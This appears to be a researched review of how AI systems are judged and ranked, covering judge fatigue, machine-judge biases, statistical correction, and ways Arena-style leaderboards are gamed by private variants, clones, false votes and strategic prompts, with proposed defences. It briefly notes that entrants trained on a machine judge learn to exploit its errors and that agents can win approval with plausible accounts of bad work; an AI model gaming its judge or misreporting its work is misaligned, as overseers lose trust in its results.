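Judging an agent often means reading a long transcript of its actions. *Counsel* (2026) puts the time at about 20 to 30 minutes per transcript, depending on the task. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students looked for the step at which a failed agent had gone wrong. When two of them read the same transcript, they named the same step 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. The study didn't measure tiredness, and the students may have disagreed because the question is hard.

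Researchers have watched how people read such records in smaller studies. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), software engineers paid close attention while a coding agent planned its work, then disengaged as it produced more text. They checked whether the program's output looked right, which takes less effort than reading the code, and investigated further only if it didn't.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent for tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When users of the new display missed an error,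 they were more confident in the agent than users of the old one. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so an agent could win votes with a plausible account of bad work.

### Keeping judges fresh

Television engineers have had rules for dealing with judge fatigue for decades. Recommendation BT.500 from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2023) limits a viewing session to half an hour. The first session should open with about five practice items, whose scores don't count. Organisers should randomise the order of the scored items, balance it so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same system, and repeat some items to check that viewers are consistent.

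Evaluations of AI often run longer than the ITU's half-hour limit. The 12 researchers who rated spoken dialogues for *F-Actor* (2026) took 56 minutes on average, and the translation sessions in *Pearmut* (2026) averaged an hour. Neither paper compared long sessions with short ones. The ITU wrote its limit for people watching television pictures, so it is only a rough guide for people reading chatbot answers.

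Randomising the order and the sides takes almost no effort. It spreads tired judges' errors evenly, so no entrant suffers from always appearing last, but it doesn't make the judges more accurate.

Attention checks mainly catch carelessness. Broukhim and colleagues began each session with a pair in which one answer was nonsense, and excluded the 12 of their 106 recruits who preferred it. A check at the start can't detect someone who tires later, and even checks throughout a session can miss gradual decline. In the photograph study, two people passed such checks although their accuracy changed over the session. Hidden repeats spaced through the session are a better test of drifting standards.

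Paying judges per item rewards them for skimming. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which had 247 paid workers rate conversations between AI agents, set a higher fee for longer transcripts and topped up pay to at least £12.71 an hour. That removes most of the reward for rushing, though the study didn't test whether it improved the ratings. Bonuses for accuracy look less promising. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people corrected labels suggested by AI, paying the top performers extra made no meaningful difference. Participants also showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors, which saved them work. Judges can similarly save work by choosing a draw if a draw needs no explanation, which is one reason to ask for written justifications, as BASALT did.

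Organisers can also ask less of judges. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), people compared images of public spaces on six criteria. Showing all six at once tired them, and they were more engaged when each comparison used only three. Shortening the material that judges see is riskier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary of an agent's work. People did best with a summary built around the task's requirements and found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. A shorter clip of a Minecraft build would tire judges less, but it might leave out the moment when the agent wrecked a village house.

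### Machine judges

A machine judge is a language model that receives a task, one or more attempts at it, and usually some criteria, and returns a verdict. It doesn't get bored, and it can judge thousands of pairs of attempts overnight.

Machine judges' decisions do depend on the order in which they see the entries. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three commercial models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals one after another, 200 times, in a new random order each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, and all three were stricter in some batches than in others. Li and Ding show that shuffling and averaging still finds the best single item if it is far enough ahead of the rest. But this method can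 misestimate how much better one group of items is than another, however many batches the organisers run.

Judging each pair in a fresh conversation avoids this, but some models then favour an answer because of its position in the pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini showed no clear bias overall. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models that reason at length before answering tended to favour the last option. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), position bias was stronger on open questions, such as writing tasks, and between closely matched models. Most contests that need human judges are of this kind. The usual remedy is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and count a win only if the verdict stays the same.

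Presentation now looks like a bigger problem than position. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 and position bias of at most 0.04. Three of the models preferred longer answers, a Claude model preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The organiser's choice of judge therefore also determines whether longer answers have an advantage.

### Agreement with people

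*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) traces the popularity of machine judges to a 2023 result in which strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time on general chat. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) says that, on subjective tasks, well-prompted machine judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, two people who read the same transcript agreed with each other less often than either did with the machine scorer. On one set of questions, the two people agreed 68% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.27.

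*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such comparisons can favour the machine. Researchers often compare the machine's mark with the median of several people's marks, but compare people with one another individually. A median is steadier than any one person's mark, so it is easier to agree with. To give people the same advantage, the paper compares each person with the median of the others. On all three tasks it covers (summaries of computer code, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code), the best machine judge from the original research agreed with the panel less well than a typical human did.

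Machине judges' apparent advantage over people on the most disputed items is partly an artifact of how researchers define those items. They call an item disputed when the human judges in the comparison disagreed about it, which makes an outside judge look better than them. When He and colleagues put a person in the machine's place for the code summaries, that person seemed to have the same advantage.

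Newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) brought no consistent improvement. Stronger models have come out since, and judging text about software isn't the same as judging songs or stories. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a more capable model is a better judge of taste.

### Correcting machine votes with human ones

Organisers don't have to choose between a few human votes and many machine ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023, uses the human votes to measure the machine's error and then subtracts it:

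estimate = machine result on the large set + (human result − machine result on the small set)

Suppose a machine judge prefers entrant A to entrant B on 62% of 10,000 prompts. On a random sample of 500 similar prompts, people prefer A 55% of the time and the machine prefers A 61% of the time. The machine's rate is 6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 prompts is 62 − 6 = 56%.

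The gain depends on how well the machine predicts individual human votes. If it matches them 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.0 points, only slightly better than the ±4.4 from the 500 human votes alone. A later version, PPI++, gives the machine's votes less weight when they predict human votes poorly. In this example, the best weight is a little under 0.6, which reduces the margin to about ±3.5. The 10,000 machine votes then reduce the margin about as much as 250 extra human votes would.

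The basic method assumes that people judge a random sample. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, adapted it to arenas by reweighting the human votes, much as Arena does. They simulated a contest between ten models with 10,000 "human" votes and 30,000 prompts that only a machine judged. Adding the machine's votes made the intervals around the scores 19% narrower, about as much as 50% more human votes would. In a separate test, the combined votes were enough to confirm which model was best in 74% of trials, compared with 52% for human votes alone. Intervals based only on the machine's votes missed the true values too often.

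In these simulations, another AI model stood in for the human voters, and its votes may be easier for a machine judge to predict than real people's. Sargent and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't depend on the simulation. As long as people's choices are partly unpredictable, organisers can't let the share of human votes on a pair shrink toward zero and still estimate its win rate with the usual precision, however good the machine judge is.

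### Entrants that are trained on the judge

A more serious objection is that the judge may not be independent of the entrants. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that developers use machine judges to train systems as well as to compare them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes how they turn a judge's verdicts into rewards for open-ended work such as medical advice. An entrant trained this way learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong. The system that led WMT's automatic ranking in 2025 is probably an example, as human judges placed it considerably lower.

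A machine judge may also be the same model as an entrant, or from the same family. Models can recognise their own writing and tend to favour it, and later research links this to a preference for familiar text in general. Reversing the order of the entries doesn't help, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that favouring one's own model family and favouring a position are distinct problems. Using judges from several companies should reduce the family preference, but not a preference that all the judges share.

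Prediction-powered inference can correct for both kinds of favouritism if people judge the favoured entrant's own work. A correction that organisers measured on last year's entrants would miss favouritism towards a new entrant trained to please the machine judge, so the new entrant needs human votes before anyone relies on its score.

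## Entering many versions and keeping the best

Even honest human votes can produce an inflated score if a developer enters several versions of a system and publishes only the best result.

### How luck rewards repeated entry

An entrant's score depends partly on which voters and prompts it gets. After about 1,000 votes on Arena, the standard error (the typical size of this random error) is around 10 points. If a developer enters ten identical copies, some will score above their true strength and others below it, and the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 copies, it will be about 20 points too high on average.

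This error is roughly proportional to √(log M / n), where M is the number of copies and n is the number of votes each copy gets. It grows slowly as the developer adds copies and halves when each copy gets four times as many votes.

Larger gains require real differences between the versions. Suppose the versions' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their scores also include random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the highest of 27 scores is typically about 45 points above the average. On average, 20² / (20² + 10²), or 80%, of that lead reflects a difference in true strength.

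| Versions entered | Luck, if identical | Real gain, if they differ | Luck, if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 28 | 7 |
| 27 | 20 | 36 | 9 |
| 50 | 22 | 40 | 10 |

Luck adds less when the versions differ, because the one with the highest score is then more likely to be the strongest.

Small gains can matter because Arena gives every entrant its own rank. In the software category in November 2026, 22 points separated the first model from the fifteenth. If the models were evenly spaced, a lucky gain of 15 points would move a model up nine or ten places.

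### Private variants on Arena

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles themselves from the site, which let them look for private variants under code names. They counted 27 from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and one from the small company Reka. Meta had another 16 on the board for questions about images. They found none from academic laboratories.

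Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, from around the site's second anniversary, reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they ran their own test with models from Cohere, an AI company. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But a developer who could withdraw the lower score would have gained several places by luck.

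They also entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so the difference is probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from a few points to about 70.

The preprint gives inconsistent figures for how much a developer could gain by testing more variants. It reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The abstract of the version that Singh and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference gives neither figure. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, in which case two variants would typically differ by about 73. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require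 a standard deviation of about 27, with a typical difference of about 30. Cohere's 38-point gap fits the smaller gain better, though one pair of models is very little evidence.

Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere and another for the Allen Institute for AI, both of which compete on Arena. The researchers disclose that Cohere has entered several models, and say they began investigating in late 2024 because one of these seemed to appear in too few battles. These ties give them a motive to find unfairness, but don't affect the math of how keeping the best of several versions raises a score.

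### Who gets the data

Entering more variants also gives a developer more of Arena's data. A developer that hosts its own variants sees every prompt users send to them. If another company hosted them, the developer had to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI could take part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka.

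Old prompts partly predict new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much the data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, where GPT-4o chose between each copy's answer and Llama 3.1 8B's. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

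| Arena's share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 200 points on the usual rating scale. The experiment shows that training on Arena's data helps models do well on Arena's prompts, at least when a machine is the judge. It does not establish Singh and colleagues' further conclusion, drawn from the flat MMLU scores, that the models had adapted to Arena without improving more generally. Training on conversations could make a chatbot better at conversation without helping it answer multiple-choice questions.

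### Silent removals

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, with no announcement, while Arena's official list named only 47 retired models. They counted 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary models as retired or inactive. Since the rates were high for all three groups, secrecy seems a bigger problem here than bias.

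A model's record stops changing when the model is retired, but users' prompts keep changing. Russian, for example, rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that is good at Russian does not benefit from this increase.

Removing models can also change the ranking of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles between four models. Most battles in the first half used one kind of task, and most in the second half used another. One model beat a second 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the other. When they retired the second model halfway through, the final order of the four changed. They chose these lopsided win rates, so the simulation shows that removals can change a ranking but doesn't show how often this happens on Arena.

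### Arena's reply

LMArena disputed most of the study. It said the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so there was no evidence of a real difference between them. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who picks the higher score is exploiting this kind of error.

LMArena also said the 100-point gain had nothing to do with its site. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the result depends on how much variation Singh and colleagues chose to put into their simulation, and that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. LMArena simulated 50 identical entrants using real Arena data and found that the highest-scoring one was rated only about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. That figure looks right, because the calculation used for the first table gives about 12 if a third of votes are draws.

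LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a version that voters really prefer, and that helping developers find it is "part of a benchmark's job". This is a good answer to the claim that large gains are fake, but a weaker one to the complaint about fairness, because a company that tests 27 versions is more likely to find one that voters like than a company that tests one.

LMArena denied favouring large laboratories. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also rejected the charge that its policy on private testing was "unstated", because LMSYS (2024) had published a policy in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would explicitly allow developers to test several variants, which the published policy had apparently not done.

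Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of "open". LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models' share of battles and put the share for open models at 40.9%. The lower figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. In the revised preprint, open-weight and fully open-source models together have 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena added that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large laboratories often make several of them.

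LMArena objected to the training experiment because ArenaHard uses a machine judge and a fixed set of prompts, so a gain there doesn't prove a gain on Arena. That objection was fair in 2025, but Arena's own work on image generators has since shown that training on its votes, together with written criteria, can move an entrant up a live leaderboard.

### How new votes remove the luck

LMArena's main protection against selection is to keep collecting votes after a model's release. New voters don't know that the developer picked a lucky variant, so their votes are right on average. Adding 3,000 new votes to the original 3,000 shrinks an 11-point error to about 5.5. If LMArena discarded the private votes, the error would vanish at once. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that developers can't profit from lucky private results if the public ranking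 uses only fresh votes.

Before the dispute, LMArena could list a model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. The model's first public score could therefore come largely from the same votes the developer had used to choose it. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 more votes arrived.

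The "preliminary" label that Arena introduced in September 2025 applies regardless of how many variants the developer tried, but the rule doesn't set a fixed number of new votes or specify whether the private votes still count afterwards. Arena can discard old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from that month onwards. A developer can still advertise a lucky preliminary score on launch day, when it attracts the most attention.

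### The five recommendations

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. The table compares them with Arena's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every result, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Only the developer sees private results, and it can withdraw a variant. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several, within the system's capacity. |
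| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. |
| Return to the original formula for choosing pairs | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, which Arena can adjust. |
| List every retired model | Adopted. |

Arena has fixed the problem of silent removals but kept private testing much as it was. Its FAQ defends the practice by saying that companies privately test many variations anyway, and that Arena gives the public a say in which ones they release. Publishing every score would discourage some of these tests, but the public learns little from tests whose results only the developer sees.

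LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that from July 2025 it would share all the votes behind the leaderboard, so that outsiders could reproduce it. But the current policy mentions sharing only a fraction of the data.

### Why clones pay when every vote is honest

Developers would still have a reason to enter clones even if every score were published. Hays and colleagues study a contest with no private testing, in which every entrant stays on the public board. They also assume that all voters have the same tastes and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Earlier proofs that clones can distort a ranking relied on voters having different tastes.

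Entering clones helps developers because they care most about their highest-placed entrant. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, there are 14 equally good entrants, and that developer's chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Each of the other developers' chances falls to 7%.

Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. Adding a clone can also slightly raise or lower the other models' scores, because voters must compare it with them. With enough entrants and enough votes for each pair, the extra chance of winning outweighs this effect, as long as the developer's model has a real chance of winning a leaderboard the developer cares about and isn't already certain to win it. With unlimited votes, the best model would always win, so clones would no longer help.

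Hays and colleagues estimated the gain on Arena by simulating new votes, taking its published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Adding a single clone moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were largest on boards with about 30 votes or fewer per pair, such as the one for coding, and for models whose scores were close to several others'. This agrees with the arithmetic for private variants, since a few points of luck move a model up the most places where scores are close together.

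### You-Rank-We-Rank

A ban on clones would be hard to enforce, because a developer can make a tiny change to a copy and call it a new model. Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank that doesn't require detecting clones. Each developer submits a ranking of its own entrants, and the organisers calculate Bradley-Terry scores from the votes as usual. They then set each entrant's final score to the lowest among its own score and those of all the entrants its developer ranked above it.

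Suppose a developer enters two identical copies, each with a true strength of 1500, and ranks Copy 1 above Copy 2. By luck, one scores 1508 and the other 1492. The developer can't know in advance which will score higher, so Copy 1 is equally likely to get either score.

| Scores from the votes | Developer's best score now | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1: 1508, Copy 2: 1492 | 1508 | 1508 |
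| Copy 1: 1492, Copy 2: 1508 | 1508 | 1492 |
| Average | 1508 | 1500 |

In the second row, the votes contradict the developer's ranking, so Copy 2 drops to 1492. The developer's best score averages 1500 over both outcomes, the same as the developer would expect from entering one copy.

Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough entrants and enough votes per pair, entering each distinct model once is nearly the best a developer can do. The most it could gain by doing anything else shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes halve it. This holds whatever ranking the developer submits. The proof assumes that votes are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, that every pair gets the same number of votes, and that the gaps between models' strengths are bounded. Real arenas meet these conditions only roughly.

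If developers rank their models correctly, the method also never increases the largest error in the scores. But a developer may not know which of its models is better. If it ranks the weaker one first, the stronger one's score drops to the weaker one's, and extra votes won't correct this.

A developer may also have a reason to misreport the order. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open-weight one has a chance of winning a board. If the developer ranks the closed model first, an unlucky result for that model could hurt the open-weight one, so the developer would rather rank the open-weight model first.

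Hays and colleagues offer a remedy for each problem. Organisers can ignore the developer's ranking when the votes clearly separate two models. The final order is then correct once there are enough votes. Or they can apply the rule separately on each board, so that a closed model can't lower the rank of an open-weight one on a board for open-weight models. Private testing would also help developers learn the right order, and Hays and colleagues support it if those votes don't count towards the public ranking. They are more favourable to private testing than Singh and colleagues, who want every private result published.

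You-Rank-We-Rank would make clones nearly useless for improving a developer's rank on the leaderboard, but a developer with five clones would still see more of the users' prompts than a rival with one entry. Organisers who want developers to have equal access to the data would also need to limit the number of entries.

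## Manipulating votes, prompts and the list of entrants

People can use clones and private variants to benefit from luck in honest votes. They can also change an open ranking by casting false votes, choosing prompts that suit one entrant, or adding entrants that hurt a rival.

Gamblers, like developers, have a reason to manipulate the rankings. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* describes a betting market, with $447,000 of trading, on which company would have Arena's highest score at noon on 31 December 2025. A gambler would need a false lead to last only until the market settled.

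### False votes

The simplest way to manipulate the votes is to vote for a favourite chatbot whenever it appears. Arena hides the entrants' names to prevent this, but some voters may recognise a chatbot from its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated such a voter using records of about 1.7 million Arena votes. The simulated voter recognised the favourite 95% of the time and skipped any battle that didn't seem to include it.

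| Change in the favourite's rank | False votes | Battles viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th (last) to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The voter has to view so many battles because, with 129 chatbots on the leaderboard, the favourite appears in only about one battle in 65.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that casting false votes in every battle promotes a model more efficiently than doing so only in battles that include it. This works because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the votes together, so an entrant's estimated strength depends on the estimated strength of its opponents.

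The invented contest used to explain that model shows the effect. A, B and C had strengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. D had faced only C, beating it 20 times out of 30, which gave D the same estimated strength as B. Suppose someone who wants D to do well adds ten false votes for C over B. These votes make B look weaker and C look stronger. D also looks stronger, even though none of the new votes involve it, because it beat C two times in three. Refitting the model puts D 94 points ahead of B and cuts A's lead over D from 120 points to 69.

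Min and colleagues compared the two approaches on six chatbots, again using about 1.7 million real votes. After 20,000 new battles, rigging only the favourite's battles had raised it by about four places on average, and rigging every battle had raised it by about ten. Rigging every battle still raised the favourite by five or six places when it never appeared in any of them. The six chatbots started at around 92nd place on average, so the results provide little evidence about the top of the board.

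When two entrants are almost level, a few votes can change which one ranks higher. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that adding nine votes could change the leader in a sample of 57,477 Arena votes. They picked the votes with the greatest effect, and the top two chatbots must have been nearly tied, so nine isn't a typical number. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites work by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which false or careless votes making up 10% of the total moved a chatbot by up to five places.

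### Prompts that suit one entrant

A voter can also help an entrant without lying or recognising any of the chatbots. If a chatbot is unusually good at Hungarian, someone can ask hundreds of questions in Hungarian and honestly vote for the better answer each time. The chatbot will win more than its usual share, and the ranking will count those votes like any others.

Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting. They tested it on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 chatbots. For each chatbot, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added as many as 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. Adding Hungarian battles raised one chatbot from 33rd to 18th, and adding Croatian battles raised another from 38th to 23rd. Adding just 500 battles changed some ranks. Choosing prompts by type, such as mathematical or creative, raised chatbots by up to 14 places.

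Copying old battles probably exaggerates the gains. The researchers used any language with at least 20 battles, so a chatbot's best language might be one in which it had been lucky a few times. The copies then repeated that luck hundreds of times, whereas new Hungarian prompts on a live site would produce new results. Gains also tended to be smaller when the chatbot's best language had more battles, as expected if the gains were partly due to luck.

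### Entrants that hurt a rival

The third method, strategic nomination, adds copies of an opponent that the favourite beats easily and the rival beats less easily. In this invented example, every pair meets equally often, so the Bradley-Terry order follows the Borda count. An entrant's place therefore depends on its average win rate against all the others, and each copy gives the same opponent more weight in that average.

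| Opponent | Favourite's win rate | Rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | 45% | 55% |
| X | 80% | 60% |
| Y | 50% | 70% |
| Average | 58% | 62% |
| Average after adding a copy of X | 64% | 61% |

The copy of X puts the favourite first, although the rival still beats it head to head.

The method works only if the favourite beats X more often than the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each entrant a single strength, would predict. Hays and colleagues assume that voters follow this model exactly. Under that assumption, a new competitor has little effect on the other entrants' chances of winning if each pair has enough votes.

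Real votes fit the model less closely. When Fleisig and colleagues added up to ten copies of the most helpful opponent, most chatbots rose by one to seven places, and one rose from 19th to 4th. Chance errors again inflated the gains, because the researchers also copied the opponent's old battles. With about 70 votes per pair on average, a win rate can easily be six percentage points too high or too low, and ten copies repeat the same error ten times.

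The list of entrants can affect a ranking even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In the same data, including or removing one family of chatbots, such as the Claude models, moved some other chatbots by up to four places. Removing a family also removes many votes, but that loss explained only some of the shifts, judging by a test that removed the same number of battles at random.

### Old votes and today's boards

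In Fleisig and colleagues' tests, false votes raised a chatbot by up to 15 or 20 places, depending on how the voter chose them. Manipulating prompts and adding entrants each raised a chatbot by up to 15 places, and together they raised one by up to 45. The 45-place gain was an extreme case, as only nine of the 55 chatbots rose more than ten places when both methods were used, while 23 did so with false votes alone.

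These gains took up to 10,000 false votes, about a tenth of the dataset, though two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000. The researchers repeated the tests on datasets from a quarter to twice the original size and found that the number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. By their count, Arena's main text board has more than 5 million votes. If the same proportions hold, moving two or three places would take up to 100,000 false votes, and the largest gains about 500,000. That is a long way to extrapolate, especially since the researchers made their larger datasets by resampling the original votes. Boards with around 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search, are easier targets.

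The votes are also old, and for ethical reasons nobody tried the methods on the live site. The results for false voting assume that the voter knows which chatbots are answering. In a separate test, the researchers could identify most open-weight models with over 80% precision, but proprietary ones with only 40–50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Fleisig and colleagues found that a chatbot's rank is easiest to change when several others score slightly higher. Arena's leading models are now closely matched, so newer leaderboards may be easier to disturb in this respect.

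### Accounts, limits and suspicious voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers, who said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already blocked bots, limited how much each visitor could do and looked for malicious voters. It was adding logins and CAPTCHAs (tests to stop bots). Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't mention checks on voters, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are now.

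Requiring verified accounts makes manipulation harder but not impossible. If each account could view 100 battles, moving a chatbot from fifth to first in the simulation would take 2,060 accounts. But five accounts could submit 500 well-chosen prompts and vote honestly on all of them. Requiring logins may also change who visits and what they ask.

Arena could also ignore repeated prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that a manipulator would then have to spend about $2.20 per battle preparing for new prompts. At that rate, climbing from fifth to first would cost over $450,000, compared with about $440 on a site with no defences. This estimate is for an outsider. The defence is weakest against developers, who have the most to gain, because they can recognise their own systems more easily.

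Fleisig and colleagues suggest stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. That would hamper someone who votes only when one favourite model appears, because they have to skip about 98 of every 100 battles. It wouldn't stop someone who votes falsely in every battle, and it would push honest visitors to vote even when they have no preference. According to Arena's changelog, the site began turning 10% of ordinary chats into battles in March 2026. Users can skip the vote, and Arena doesn't use the battles they skip. Skipping is therefore normal, and only very long runs of it look suspicious.

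A site can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. The test that Huang, Nasr and colleagues designed catches someone who always backs one chatbot and otherwise votes at random, but misses someone who otherwise follows the public ranking. When Min and colleagues' simulated voter made about 20% of its votes ordinary ones, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the favoured chatbot kept more than 85% of its gain. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose publishing slightly wrong scores, so that anyone who copies them stands out, but this would make the public ranking less accurate and defeat much of the purpose of publishing it.

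Such tests can also flag honest voters. The study's threshold would flag about one in 100 typical voters by chance, and would flag people with unusual but sincere tastes more often. Removing the votes of people with unusual tastes would hide real disagreement.

Min and colleagues tried discarding individual votes that past results made unlikely. At the strictest setting, rigging every battle still raised a chatbot six or seven places. That setting would also seriously distort honest results. If one chatbot beats another 75% of the time, the filter discards every new vote for the weaker one, so the stronger one appears to win every new battle.

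Organisers could instead refuse to announce a change of rank until the two entrants' confidence intervals no longer overlap. Across the datasets that Oyarhoseini and colleagues studied, changing a ranking then took about 13 times as many added votes on average. In the Arena sample, swapping the 22nd and 23rd chatbots took 26 added votes instead of two. That is still very few, but the rule creates no extra work for honest voters and stops organisers from announcing differences that might be due to chance.

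### Equal weight for groups of prompts

Account checks don't stop strategic prompting, because the votes can be honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight. Extra Hungarian prompts would then change only the Hungarian part of the result.

But equal weights can make it easy to manipulate the result through a small group. Their dataset has about 40 languages, so each would count for 2.5% of the result. If a language has only 20 genuine battles, 180 strategic ones would make up 90% of its votes and about 2.3% of the whole result. Without grouping, they would make up less than 0.2%. A safer rule would give each group a fixed share based on its normal usage and leave out groups with too few votes.

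Organisers also have to guess which groups a manipulator will use, since the manipulator can choose any kind of prompt that suits their favoured entrant. Fleisig and colleagues sketch a version of the Bradley-Terry model that avoids fixed groups by giving similar battles less weight as they accumulate, but they haven't tested it.

### Harmonic weighting

The simplest defence against strategic nomination is to refuse to list many similar entrants at the same time. Arena decides which models to list and may retire an older model when a newer one in the same series arrives, so ten copies of one system probably wouldn't stay listed for long.

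Fleisig and colleagues also tested a harmonic version of the Borda count. An ordinary Borda count gives one point for each step up a voter's list. The harmonic version gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, so adding entrants near the bottom changes little. They cite studies of elections in the Pacific countries of Kiribati and Nauru. Politicians in both countries used strategic voting and strategic nomination, but these tactics seem to have worked far less well in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version.

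To adapt this to pairwise votes, the researchers first order the chatbots by how many others each one beats head to head. A win by the chatbot in place r then counts as

(1 − β) + β/r

Here β sets the strength of the correction, and β = 0 gives the ordinary ranking. The last column below measures agreement with that ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

| β | Largest gain from added entrants | Average gain | Agreement |
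|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a setting of 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the average one. A setting of 0.5 looks at least as good because it lowers both gains and changes the ranking less.

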